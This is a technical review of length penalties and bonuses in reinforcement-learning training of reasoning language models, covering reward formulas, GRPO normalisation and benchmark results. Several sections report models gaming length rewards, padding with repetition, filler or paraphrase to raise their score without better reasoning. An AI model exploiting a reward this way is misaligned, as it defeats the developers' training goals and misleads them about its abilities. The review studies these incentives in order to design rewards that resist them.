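They trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models on 3,200 mathematics problems for 100 steps. With α at 0.1, the larger model's responses on MATH-500 fell from about 4,000 to 2,800 tokens, and accuracy fell by 1 point. With α at 0.2, its responses on AIME 2024 fell from about 14,000 to 9,000 tokens, and accuracy fell by 2 points. The highest setting, 0.4, shortened responses very quickly and reduced accuracy more.

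Some of that reduction would have happened without the penalty, since responses to both tests also got shorter with α at 0, when the reward depended only on correctness. Arora and Zanette suggest that their training problems may have been too easy, or that the models still produced unnecessary text because they had been trained by imitation and not yet by reinforcement learning. Comparison with α at 0 therefore better isolates the penalty's effect. With α at 0.2, the penalty cut a further 22% of tokens on AIME 2024 and 77% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. The cut was larger on the problems that needed less reasoning, which is what comparing each response's length with the average for its problem should encourage.

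Like the Kimi Team, Arora and Zanette tried DPO and fine-tuning on the shortest correct answers. Both methods did worse than stopping the original model at a token limit.

Arora and Zanette subtract the average reward of the other responses to the problem from each response's reward, but do not divide by the standard deviation. When they added that division, as GRPO does, response length and accuracy both dropped sharply. They note that if every answer in a group is right, dividing by the standard deviation can cancel α, so that even a weak penalty strongly favors shorter responses. Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, used a similar reward and found a different problem, caused by subtracting the mean. When most of a group is right, a long right answer can fall below the mean, and training then makes it less likely.

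Yuan and colleagues found Arora and Zanette's penalty much more harmful than the original experiments suggest. With the best of four values of α for each setup, accuracy was 68% on the logic puzzles and 35.5% in the DeepScaleR setup, compared with 79% and 47.2% without a length term. They attribute the difference from the original experiments to longer training, since 100 steps may be too few for the damage to appear. But they list GRPO as the algorithm for all three mathematics setups, and GRPO normally includes the division that Arora and Zanette found harmful. The mathematics results therefore do not show whether the penalty itself fails in long runs or only in combination with GRPO.

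## The cosine length reward and padding under length bonuses

The cosine length reward gives wrong answers more reward as they get longer and right answers less, whereas Kimi's formula takes reward away from long wrong answers. Yeo and colleagues designed the cosine reward after their run with a plain correctness reward, in which responses outgrew the context window and accuracy fell. They wanted the model to think longer on problems it was likely to get wrong, without reaching the context limit.

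### The formula

The reward follows three rules:

- Right answers earn more than wrong ones.
- A shorter right answer earns more than a longer one, to save computing.
- A longer wrong answer earns more than a shorter one, to encourage the model to keep working on problems it finds hard.

Right and wrong answers each have their own curve, with the same formula but different end points:

$$R(L) = r_L + \frac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{max}}\right)$$

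L is the response length and L_max is the limit. The reward is r_0 at zero length and approaches r_L near the limit. The formula in the paper's appendix swaps these two values if read literally, so this version follows the definitions in the main text. A response that reaches the limit gets a separate penalty instead, whatever it contains.

By default, a right answer earns between +2 and +1, a wrong one between −10 and 0, and a response that reaches the limit −10. In the 16K context window, the problem can take up 2,048 tokens and the response 14,336. These settings give the following rewards:

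| Response length | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 tokens | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 tokens | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 tokens | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 14,336 tokens | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 14,336 tokens (limit) | −10 | −10 |

Both curves are steepest in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. A wrong answer of 12,000 tokens already scores −0.64, so lengthening it further raises the reward only slightly, while reaching the limit lowers it sharply.

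The reward varies by 10 points for wrong answers but by only 1 for right answers. On a problem the model never solves, training therefore favours the longest response that stays within the limit, whereas Kimi's penalty would favour a short one.

### When padding pays

The third rule is meant to encourage more reasoning, but the reward depends only on the number of tokens and whether the answer is right. Padding makes a response longer without changing its chance of being right, so its effect on the expected reward is easy to calculate.

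Let p be the chance that the model gets a problem right, and let f measure how far along the curve a response is, from 0 at no tokens to 1 at the limit. A right answer then earns 2 − f and a wrong one −10 + 10f. The expected reward is

p(2 − f) + (1 − p)(−10 + 10f) = 12p − 10 + (10 − 11p)f

This rises with length whenever 10 − 11p is positive, that is, when p is below 10/11, or about 91%. In general, if the reward for wrong answers has a range of W and the reward for right answers a range of C, padding pays when

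$$p < \frac{W}{W + C}$$

Padding lowers the model's expected reward only on problems that it almost always solves. The table shows how the expected reward changes when a model pads a response from 3,584 tokens to 10,752.

| Chance of being right | Expected reward at 3,584 tokens | Expected reward at 10,752 tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −8.54 | −1.46 | +7.07 |
| 20% | −6.46 | −0.94 | +5.52 |
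| 50% | −3.34 | −0.16 | +3.18 |
| 80% | −0.22 | 0.62 | +0.85 |
| 95% | 1.33 | 1.02 | −0.32 |

Yeo and colleagues' Llama model solved about half of the MATH-500 problems before reinforcement learning, so the 50% row is close to the average case at the start of training. Padding gains 3.18 points in that row. At a fixed length of 7,168 tokens, a right answer earns 6.5 points more than a wrong one, so the model would have to raise its chance of being right by 49 percentage points to gain as much from better reasoning.

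Padding raises the expected reward on problems where the model's accuracy is below a threshold. The threshold depends on how much the reward varies with length for wrong answers relative to right ones, so a developer can move it. It is 50% if the two ranges are equal, and 20% if the range for wrong answers is a quarter of the range for right ones. But any setting that gives longer wrong answers a higher reward leaves some problems on which padding helps, because the reward doesn't distinguish useful reasoning from filler.

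The calculation describes an incentive, but a model may not learn to exploit it by padding. The calculation also leaves out the penalty for reaching the length limit, which makes very long responses risky for a model that cannot control their length precisely.

### What happened in training

In Yeo and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine reward kept response length and training accuracy much steadier than the plain reward. The resulting model also did better on the test problems.

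It is less clear which part of the reward caused the improvement. Under the plain reward, a response that overran the window scored 0, the same as any wrong answer. The cosine reward changed which lengths were favoured and also added a −10 penalty at the limit. Yeo and colleagues list no run that uses the limit penalty alone, so that penalty may account for much of the improvement.

They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the cosine reward and a penalty on repeated text. Its MATH-500 score rose from 84.0% to 85.9%, and its average over four tests rose from 47.3% to 49.7%. They give no score for the same starting model trained with the plain reward, because that run failed.

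To see how the settings affected length, Yeo and colleagues tried three other versions, all with the repetition penalty:

| Version | Right answer, short to long | Wrong answer, short to long | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 to 5 | −10 to 0 | −10 |
| C | 10 to 9 | −10 to 0 | −10 |

Version A reverses the second rule and gives longer correct answers a higher reward. Padding then raises the expected reward on any problem the model can sometimes solve. Response length grew very rapidly, and test performance fell because the model was less able to finish within the context window. Version A also has no extra penalty for reaching the length limit, which probably made the growth worse.

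Versions B and C have the same ranges as the default, so the padding threshold is 91% for both. Yet Yeo and colleagues found that responses were longer when right answers earned less relative to wrong ones, which they describe as learned risk aversion. With a reward of 6 for a short right answer and −10 for a short wrong one, answering early has a positive expected value only if the model is more than 62.5% likely to be right. With a reward of 10 for a short right answer, the figure is 50%.

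That explanation assumes that if the model doesn't answer early, it can expect a reward of about zero, the same as for a long wrong answer. If a long response would be just as likely to be right as an early answer, the level of the reward makes no difference. Rescaling is another possible cause. Yeo and colleagues note that training software commonly normalises rewards or advantages. If it did so here, the larger gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers in version C would make the same variation in reward with length count for less.

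The length limit also affects the incentive, because it stretches or compresses both reward curves. Yeo and colleagues compared windows of 4K, 8K and 16K tokens, using the same number of training samples, and got the best results with 8K. They concluded that a model may need more training to make use of a larger window. But changing the window also changed the reward. A wrong answer of 3,072 tokens scores −5 in the 8K window and −8.9 in the 16K one. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of a larger window from the effect of a stronger incentive to use it.

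### Repetition on hard problems

With enough training, the model began to exploit the reward. On hard questions, it lengthened its responses by repeating itself instead of learning to solve the problems. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

The calculation predicts padding here because the incentive is largest on problems the model seldom solves. Yeo and colleagues observed the same relationship during training. When accuracy was low, the cosine reward increased length more, the model repeated itself more, and stopping the repetition required a stronger penalty.

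Their repetition penalty works on sequences of 40 tokens. A program moves through the response one token at a time and checks whether the next 40 tokens have already appeared in the same order. If they have, each of the 40 gets a penalty of −0.05. The first occurrence is not penalised, and a token that belongs to several repeated sequences is penalised only once. If a model copies a 100-token passage word for word, the copy reduces the reward by 5 points.

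At the steepest part of the curve, an extra token adds about 0.0011 to the reward for a wrong answer. The penalty for repeating a token is about 45 times that, so exact copying no longer raises the reward. But the model can avoid the penalty by changing at least one token in every 40. It could paraphrase an earlier step, for example, or work through a list of nearly identical cases with different numbers.

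### Why the penalty falls on the repeated tokens

Yeo and colleagues found that the repetition penalty worked best when it applied only to the repeated tokens instead of to the whole response, presumably because this made it easier for the model to learn what to avoid. The penalty can be targeted this way because the location of the repetition is known, whereas the correctness reward is given once, at the end of the response.

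They controlled how far back the penalty reached with a discount factor, which sets how quickly a reward's effect shrinks for earlier tokens. At a factor of 1, every earlier token gets the full penalty, including useful reasoning that preceded the repetition. At 0.99, a token 100 places earlier gets 37% of the penalty, and one 500 places earlier gets less than 1%.

The correctness reward needs a higher discount factor, because at 0.99 a good step 1,000 tokens before the answer would get almost no credit. Yeo and colleagues therefore changed PPO to give each reward its own discount factor. The table shows the Llama model's accuracy in per cent. TheoremQA contains science and mathematics problems, and the last column shows accuracy on a sample of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects.

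| Correctness discount | Repetition discount | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

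The results clearly favour leaving the correctness reward undiscounted. The evidence for a local repetition penalty is weaker. Discounting the penalty by a factor of 0.999 did best on three of the four tests, but a factor of 0.99, which Yeo and colleagues used in most of their other runs, did worse than no discount on every test except MATH-500.

Lowering the correctness discount also made the model write "alternatively" more often. It quickly dropped approaches that did not lead straight to an answer, and its accuracy fell. Frequent changes of approach can therefore accompany worse reasoning, so counting words like "alternatively" is a poor way to judge whether a longer response is better.

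In a separate comparison, adding the repetition penalty to the cosine reward shortened responses and improved test results, which suggests that much of the removed text was padding.

### Bonuses paid for every token

The cosine reward at least gives longer right answers a smaller reward. A simple length bonus adds reward for every extra token whether the answer is right or wrong, so padding raises the expected reward on every problem.

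Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, tested such a bonus on Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that answers questions about images and was already trained to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning without a length term raised its accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of spatial and visual questions, from 55.6% to 66.0%. But its reasoning before the answer shrank to a generic sentence, such as a statement that it would measure the distance to each object.

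The researchers wanted fuller reasoning, so they added 0.001 points per token to a reward that already gave one point for a right answer and one for the correct format. Responses became much longer, but accuracy stayed roughly flat. In one example, the model was asked where a giraffe was in relation to a person. It repeated statements about which of them was above, below or in front of the other until it reached the token limit.

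The model padded its responses even though the length bonus was small. A response had to be 1,000 tokens longer to earn as much as a right answer, and the researchers' main run allowed only 700 tokens in total. If the same limit applied to the run with the bonus, a right answer in the correct format always scored more than a wrong one.

Another result from Zhou and colleagues casts doubt on the reason for adding the bonus. They trained the base version of the model, which had no instruction training, without a length term. Its responses grew longer as it became more accurate, and it began to reconsider its earlier conclusions, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero had. But it scored 59.5% on CV-Bench, while the instruction-trained model, which reasoned in one sentence, scored 66.0%. The two had different starting points, so this does not show that reasoning was harmful, but it does show that a good score on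 this test did not require long responses.

Length bonuses have had similar problems in mathematics. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models exploited rewards intended to encourage longer and more complex reasoning. In an earlier evaluation for the same study, right answers were on average much shorter than wrong ones, which should have raised doubts about rewarding length. The study also describes a reward for the number of complex reasoning actions in a response, capped to make it harder to exploit.

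In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) reproduced the study's length bonus, which adds the response's length, as a fraction of the maximum, to the correctness term. By step 54 of training, 52.9% of responses were cut off at the limit, and accuracy had dropped badly.

This is unsurprising, because under the formula a response that runs to the length limit gets no reward for correctness but still gets the full length bonus of 1, the same amount a right answer earns for correctness. On problems the model seldom solves, running to the limit therefore earns close to the highest reward it can expect. The cosine reward instead gives a response that reaches the limit −10.

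The length bonus in the subjective-task study described earlier also led to padding. These experiments used different models and kinds of problem, so padding does not seem to depend on a particular training setup.

### A reward that peaks halfway

Xin and colleagues wanted to know how much a model could learn without anyone checking its answers. Their reward has two parts. The first gives the model 1 point for putting a valid mathematical expression in the answer box, whether or not it is right. The second depends on length, rising from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the maximum length, then falling to −1 at the maximum. A response without a valid expression cannot score above 0.

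They trained several models with GRPO and compared the results with those of an ordinary correctness reward. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another set of competition problems.

| Model | Before training | Correctness | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
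| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama 3.1) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

The format reward alone produced most of the improvement in the Qwen models. Xin and colleagues conclude that the training mainly brought out abilities the models already had. In the other two models, adding the length component raised the average score by a further 5.3 and 4.1 points, but both still scored lower than they did with the correctness reward.

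More than half of the 7-billion-parameter model's lead over the correctness reward comes from two more correct answers on AIME, so the lead is less impressive than it looks.

Below the halfway point, padding a response raises this reward on every problem, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Yet Xin and colleagues found little lasting repetition. They measured the longest passage that appeared more than once in each MATH-500 response, relative to the response's length. Repetition was high at first, largely because the model wrote the answer box repeatedly, but it dropped within 15 steps and stayed low. Responses got shorter for about 30 steps and then longer again, with more checking and step-by-step working.

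Several features of the experiment may explain the difference from Yeo and colleagues' result:

- The model gained nothing by going past half the maximum length.
- It had to finish with a valid expression to earn a positive reward, so it could not simply repeat itself up to the limit.
- Training was much shorter. About 100 steps with 128 problems and eight responses each comes to some 100,000 responses, while the settings for Yeo and colleagues' repetition experiment imply about 960,000.
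- The measure only detects exact repetition, and it averages over a test that contains many easy problems. It would miss paraphrased padding.

Xin and colleagues show one case of padding. Given a word problem about dog walkers, the model arrived at x = 0, which the question ruled out. It then wrote several times that it would solve the equation step by step again, each time repeating the same algebra and getting the same result. Yeo and colleagues also saw repetition when a model could not solve a problem.

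The position of the peak mattered little within a broad range. With the peak at 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the maximum length, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged between 55.4% and 57.4%. Moving the peak to 100% removed the penalty for long responses, and response length quickly approached the limit, as it had with the simple bonus. With the peak at 10%, responses kept shrinking, and accuracy declined after an early rise.

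Xin and colleagues also say that the exact shape of the curve is unimportant, which is hard to reconcile with their own results. A version made of two straight lines, with the same peak and end points, averaged 51.0%, which is 5.8 points below the curved version and slightly below the format reward alone. Either the shape matters a good deal, or differences of this size can arise by chance, in which case the advantage of the length part is also uncertain.

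### A bonus with a cap

Another way to discourage padding is to stop increasing the bonus at a set length. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards*, did this for Geo-R1, a model trained to match a street-level panorama to one of five satellite images. They adapted the cosine reward so that a right answer earns between 0 and +0.5 for length and a wrong one between −1 and 0. Both rise with length up to 2,048 tokens and then level off.

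Xu and colleagues say this removes the incentive to pad, because a response gains no reward for length beyond the cap. But they also set the maximum response length to 2,048 tokens, so no response could exceed the cap. Below the cap, the reward rises with length for both right and wrong answers. The incentive to pad is in one respect stronger than under the original cosine reward, because padding increases the reward even on problems the model always solves.

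Early in training, as this would suggest, the model's responses grew longer and filled with meaningless or redundant text until many of them reached the limit and the reward fell sharply. Over the next 500 or so steps, however, the responses became shorter and accuracy recovered. The finished model's responses averaged 379 tokens, and it chose the right image 82.4% of the time, up from 23.1% before reinforcement learning.

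At 379 tokens, a right answer earns only about 0.04 of the 0.5 points available for length. The model therefore ended up earning little of the bonus, which the incentive alone would not predict. Xu and colleagues attribute the change to the length term, a separate penalty for repeated text, and the loss of accuracy and format rewards when a response hit the limit and was cut off. The length term may also have had a small weight. The researchers did not train a version without the length bonus, so it is unclear whether the bonus helped the model or only delayed it.

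### The cosine reward in a medical model

Other developers have adopted the cosine reward in its original form. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) mentions one such project, by Wen and colleagues. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) describe another in more detail in *Gazal-R1*. They used GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice medical questions, and turned to the cosine reward after a penalty on overlong responses had shortened the average response too much.

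With the cosine reward, responses gradually got longer. Adly and colleagues took this as a sign of more thorough reasoning, but they also noticed that the model raised its score by repeating phrases. They added a penalty that lowers the reward for the whole response if too many of its three-word sequences are repeats. This catches shorter repetitions than Yeo and colleagues' 40-token version, but it gives the model no signal about which words caused the penalty. It also needs a threshold, because ordinary medical writing reuses many three-word phrases.

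Around step 526, the model began adding meaningless phrases and filler, putting asterisks around nearly every word and making errors of logic. It later recovered. Adly and colleagues credit the combination of rewards for the recovery, but they had no comparison run. The cosine reward may have caused the problems, but so may two other things. Adly and colleagues had removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the model had already been through all of its training questions once.

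Multiple-choice questions may encourage padding. Adly and colleagues found that the model could reach the right letter through faulty reasoning, because the answers were often easy to guess. When a model is guessing, more text barely changes its chance of being right, so the padding threshold applies.

Reinforcement learning raised Gazal-R1's score from 79.3% to 81.6% on the medical part of MMLU-Pro and from 77.6% to 79.6% on PubMedQA, a test based on research abstracts. On two other medical tests, one score rose and the other fell, both by less than half a point. Adly and colleagues did not test the cosine reward separately from the accuracy, format and repetition rewards, so these gains are weak evidence that the longer responses helped.

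## How a small length term can outweigh correctness

A length term with a small weight can still outweigh correctness, because training uses advantages, which depend on how an answer's reward compares with others in its group. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and the length term can change the reward by at most 0.1. A model then loses far more reward by making a mistake than it gains by being brief. But if every answer in a group is right, GRPO can give the length term as much influence as correctness normally has. If most are right, a length penalty can put a long right answer below the group's mean, and training then makes that answer less likely.

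### When correctness cancels out

Suppose every response in a group is right. With R for the correctness term, f for the length term and w for its weight, each response earns R + w × f. R is the same for all of them, so the mean reward is R + w × (mean of f), and the standard deviation is w × (standard deviation of f). The GRPO advantage is then

$$A_i = \frac{(R + w f_i) - (R + w\,\text{mean}(f))}{w\,\text{std}(f)} = \frac{f_i - \text{mean}(f)}{\text{std}(f)}$$

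Neither R nor w remains in the result. The table shows this calculation for four correct answers, with a penalty equal to the length divided by 10,000.

| Tokens | Length term | Reward at weight 1 | Reward at weight 0.01 | Advantage at either weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.998 | +1.34 |
| 3,000 | −0.3 | 0.70 | 0.997 | +0.45 |
| 4,000 | −0.4 | 0.60 | 0.996 | −0.45 |
| 5,000 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.995 | −1.34 |

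At a weight of 0.01, the rewards differ by at most 0.003, yet the advantages are as large as at a weight of 1. They are similar in size to the +1 and −1 that right and wrong answers get in a group with equal numbers of each. The advantages don't depend on the scale of the length differences either, so answers of 2,000, 2,010, 2,020 and 2,030 tokens would get the same four advantages.

The small constant that software adds to the denominator prevents this only at extremely low weights. If the constant is 0.000001, the weight in the example would have to fall to about 0.00001 before the advantages halved.

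Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, call this the normalisation-amplification problem. They analyse a reward that multiplies the score of a right answer by a number slightly below 1 for every reasoning token. They argue that groups in which every answer is right then divert training from problems the model still gets wrong towards small savings in length.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with a 0-or-1 reward, the update for a problem contrasts the right answers with the wrong ones, and the group's standard deviation sets its size. This multiplier is 0.5 for an even split, 0.24 if 15 of 16 answers are right, and 0 if all are. A length penalty can also produce just two reward values, for example when all 16 answers are right but eight have 2,000 tokens and eight have 2,010. The same result then applies, with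 short and long in place of right and wrong. The multiplier is 0.5 for any nonzero penalty weight, about twice that of a group with one wrong answer.

How often this happens depends on accuracy and group size. If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, all G responses are right with probability p^G:

| Chance of a right answer | All 8 responses right | All 16 responses right |
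|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| 75% | 10% | 1% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% |

Real training sets mix easy and hard problems, so groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong are more common than they would be if every problem were equally hard. A model that solves half of its problems 99% of the time and the other half 81% of the time has an average accuracy of 90%, and 44% of its groups of 16 answers would be all correct. If it solved every problem 90% of the time, only 19% of the groups would be.

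The weight cancels in the same way in an all-wrong group, unless the length term is correct-only.

A length penalty is meant to shorten answers to problems that a model always solves, so the effect is not harmful in itself. Correctness also affects the advantages again as soon as a shortened answer is wrong, and a single wrong answer among 16 gets an advantage of about −3.9. But lowering the penalty's weight does not reduce the pressure to shorten answers in groups where every answer is correct, and a habit of stopping early can carry over to problems that need more reasoning.

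### What the weight still controls

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive the same cancellation for a penalty on the tokens a model writes after it first reaches its final answer. They also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with GRPO for 250 steps, with penalties of 0.0002 and 0.0005 per token. The lower penalty gave 4.0% higher accuracy but a 4.4% smaller reduction in length.

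These findings are compatible because most runs also contain mixed groups. In a mixed group, the advantage formula of Li, Lou and colleagues divides both terms by the same number, so the weight still sets how much length counts relative to correctness. The relative influence of length also depends on how evenly the group is split. Suppose the length term is unrelated to correctness and has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a weight of 0.3. Length then contributes a standard deviation of 0.03 to the reward. Correctness contributes 0.5 if half the answers are right and 0.24 if 15 of 16 are, so the contribution from length is 6% as large as that from correctness in the first case and 12% in the second. If all 16 answers are right, all of the variation in reward comes from length.

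Li, Lou and colleagues found that adding a length term lowered the correctness reward during training at every weight they tried. They propose instead multiplying the correctness reward by a factor that shrinks as length grows. This stops a model from earning reward through brevity alone, and the correctness reward kept improving in their runs. But when the correctness reward is 0 or 1, multiplying is equivalent to applying a length term only to correct answers. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards still differ only by length, and GRPO still scales up those differences.

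### Right answers below the mean

In groups that contain both right and wrong answers, a correct-only length penalty can cause the problem that Vollmer found, in which training discourages a long right answer. A short calculation shows when this happens. Let g be the penalty on one right answer before weighting, ḡ the average penalty among the right answers, and p the share of the group that is right. The answer earns 1 − wg, and a wrong answer earns 0, so the group's mean is p(1 − wḡ). The right answer falls below the mean if 1 − wg is less than p(1 − wḡ), which rearranges to

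$$w(g - p\bar{g}) > 1 - p$$

With the earlier penalty of length divided by 10,000, a 6,000-token answer has g = 0.6. If the correct answers average 3,000 tokens, ḡ is 0.3. The table gives the weight above which training discourages the 6,000-token answer.

| Share of the group that is right | Highest weight before the long right answer falls below the mean |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.11 |
| 75% | 0.67 |
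| 90% | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 |

For example, at 90% accuracy and a weight of 0.5, the long answer earns 0.70 and the group's mean is 0.765, so the long answer's advantage is negative. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantage but not its sign.

*Think Dense, Not Long* attributes the problem to a diluted baseline. Wrong answers receive no length penalty, so they lower the group's average penalty. If half the answers are right and those average 4,000 tokens, the formula compares each right answer's length with 2,000 tokens instead of 4,000. That comparison alone overstates the penalty's effect, because each right answer also gains 1 − p over the wrong ones, where p is the share of right answers. In a group with both right and wrong answers, a right answer with a positive reward can fall below the group's mean reward only if it is longer than the average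 right answer.

The threshold is also lowest on problems the model usually solves, where long answers are least necessary. The main concern is that training discourages even the sound steps in a long answer, and the model may need those steps for harder problems.

### A cap on the weight

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, use this inequality to set the weight separately for each group. They penalise a right answer for every token beyond a target length and give wrong answers no length term. In the notation above, their weight is

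$$w = \frac{1 - p}{g_{max} - p\bar{g}}$$

where g_max is the penalty on the longest right answer. That answer then has an advantage of exactly zero, and shorter right answers have positive ones. If every answer is right, 1 − p is zero and so is the weight, which also prevents the first effect. The cost is that all-right groups no longer teach the model to be brief, even though they contain the problems on which brevity is safest.

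The target is an estimate of the length at which an answer is most likely to be correct. Hu and colleagues assume that the lengths of all responses, and of the correct ones, follow normal distributions. If all responses average 5,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and the correct ones average 4,000 with a standard deviation of 1,500, the target is about 2,700. The assumption is rough. In a check with 64 responses per problem, the lengths of all responses passed the stricter of two normality tests on only 20% of problems. In training, the estimate comes from only eight responses.

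The cap keeps correct responses from getting negative advantages, but the penalty can still be severe because Hu and colleagues always use the highest weight the cap allows. Suppose eight of 16 responses are correct, four with 1,000 tokens and four with 1,010, and the target lies between the two lengths. The longer correct responses lose two thirds of a point for ten extra tokens.

In the experiments, the method shortened responses considerably with little loss of accuracy. After 150 training steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's responses on MATH-500 fell from 5,420 to 2,645 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.5%. On AIME 2025, its responses fell from 15,199 to 8,431 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 24.2% to 25.0%, which is one more correct answer in 120 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same test rose from 35.0% to 40.8%.

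Hu and colleagues also trained the smaller model with a fixed weight. It averaged 57.5% accuracy over three tests, compared with 61.9% with the changing weight, and its responses were shorter. This is weaker evidence for the cap than it seems, because the fixed weight was 0.001 per token, so a right answer more than 1,000 tokens over the target scored below a wrong one. A much smaller fixed weight would have been a fairer comparison.

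Li, Lou and colleagues consider it too strict to require a positive advantage for every right answer. If 15 of 16 answers are right, they argue, some of the longer ones may inevitably fall below the mean reward. They set the strength of their length factor so that representative right answers stay above the mean. The cap keeps all the right answers above it by making the length weight very small when nearly every answer in the group is right. The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on how much a developer wants to shorten answers to nearly solved problems.

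### Comparing right answers only with each other

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, regard negative advantages for right answers as the main reason why length penalties reduce accuracy. Their example has six responses, three of them right:

| Response | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty | Advantage without penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 1 | 0.73 | +1 | +1.58 |
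| Right, 2,500 tokens | 1 | 0.60 | +1 | +1.15 |
| Right, 4,000 tokens | 1 | 0.20 | +1 | −0.18 |
| Wrong, any length | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.85 |

Li, Chen and colleagues give −0.17 for the longest right answer because they divide by the group size minus one when calculating the standard deviation. In either case, the penalty makes training discourage an answer it would otherwise have reinforced.

This example uses Arora and Zanette's penalty with its strength setting, α, at 1, but they used at most 0.4. By the inequality above, α must exceed about 0.9 to reverse the sign in this group, though a lower α can do so when more of the group is right. In another constructed example, with eight right answers out of ten, Li, Chen and colleagues found at least one right answer with a negative advantage under each of six published length rewards. Arora and Zanette's penalty, at an α of 0.4, gave a negative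 advantage only to the longest right answer, at −0.02. HAPO, which compares answers with the shortest right one found so far, gave negative advantages to six of the eight.

Their alternative, Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization (DRPO), gives each right answer a positive weight that depends only on the other right answers:

$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\lambda}}{\text{mean of } e^{s/\lambda} \text{ over the right answers}}, \qquad s_i = 1 - \frac{\text{length}_i}{\text{maximum length}}$$

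A smaller value of the setting λ strengthens the preference for short answers. With a maximum of 8,000 tokens, the three right answers in the example get weights of 1.20, 1.06 and 0.73 when λ is 0.5, and 1.86, 0.99 and 0.15 when λ is 0.1. Training raises the probability of right answers in proportion to these weights and lowers the probability of wrong ones, regardless of their length. The long right answer always gets some reinforcement, but it can still become rarer because probabilities add up to 1 and training raises those of the short answers more.

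Li, Chen and colleagues trained three DeepSeek models for 1,000 steps and tested them on four sets of mathematics problems, from GSM8K to AIME. With the 7-billion-parameter model, DRPO reduced the average response from 3,053 tokens to 1,502, and accuracy fell by 2.6% of its original value. Arora and Zanette's penalty reduced the average from 2,975 tokens to 1,841, and accuracy fell by 7.1% of its original value. Both comparisons are with the same method without its length term. This helps separate the effect of the length term from that of DRPO's objective, DisCO, which replaces GRPO's and could change accuracy by itself.

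The method did best on easy problems. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses shrank from 1,563 to 356 tokens with a relative accuracy loss of 1.1%. On AIME, the published scores, which combine length and accuracy, imply a relative accuracy loss of more than 7% for the same model at the strongest setting. Shortening responses therefore still reduced accuracy on hard problems, even though the method reinforced every right answer. DRPO's lead was also small with an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model, where its best combined score was 0.297, compared with 0.251 for Arora and Zanette's penalty.

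### Separate advantages for correctness and length

Nvidia's Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), published in January 2026, keeps the wrong answers in the comparison but calculates an advantage for each reward before adding them. Liu and colleagues were concerned that GRPO loses information by adding the rewards first. If two responses have total rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, using a standard deviation calculated with the group size minus one. It gives the same advantages for totals of 0 and 2, even though the better response now meets both requirements instead of one. GDPO gives −0.71 and +0.71 for totals of 0 and 1, and −1.41 and +1.41 for totals of 0 and 2.

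For correctness R and length f, the GDPO calculation is

$$A_i = w_R\,\frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} + w_f\,\frac{f_i - \text{mean}(f)}{\text{std}(f)}$$

The algorithm then subtracts the mean of these values over the whole training batch and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps their scale steady. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

When every answer in a group is correct, the correctness term is zero and only the length term remains, but the length weight now affects the advantages. GDPO applies the weight after dividing by the group's standard deviation, and the later division uses one number for the entire batch. With a length weight of 0.25, the advantages in the first table would run from +0.34 to −0.34 before the batch step, instead of from +1.34 to −1.34. GDPO still scales up small differences in length, because it divides the length term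 by its standard deviation within the group.

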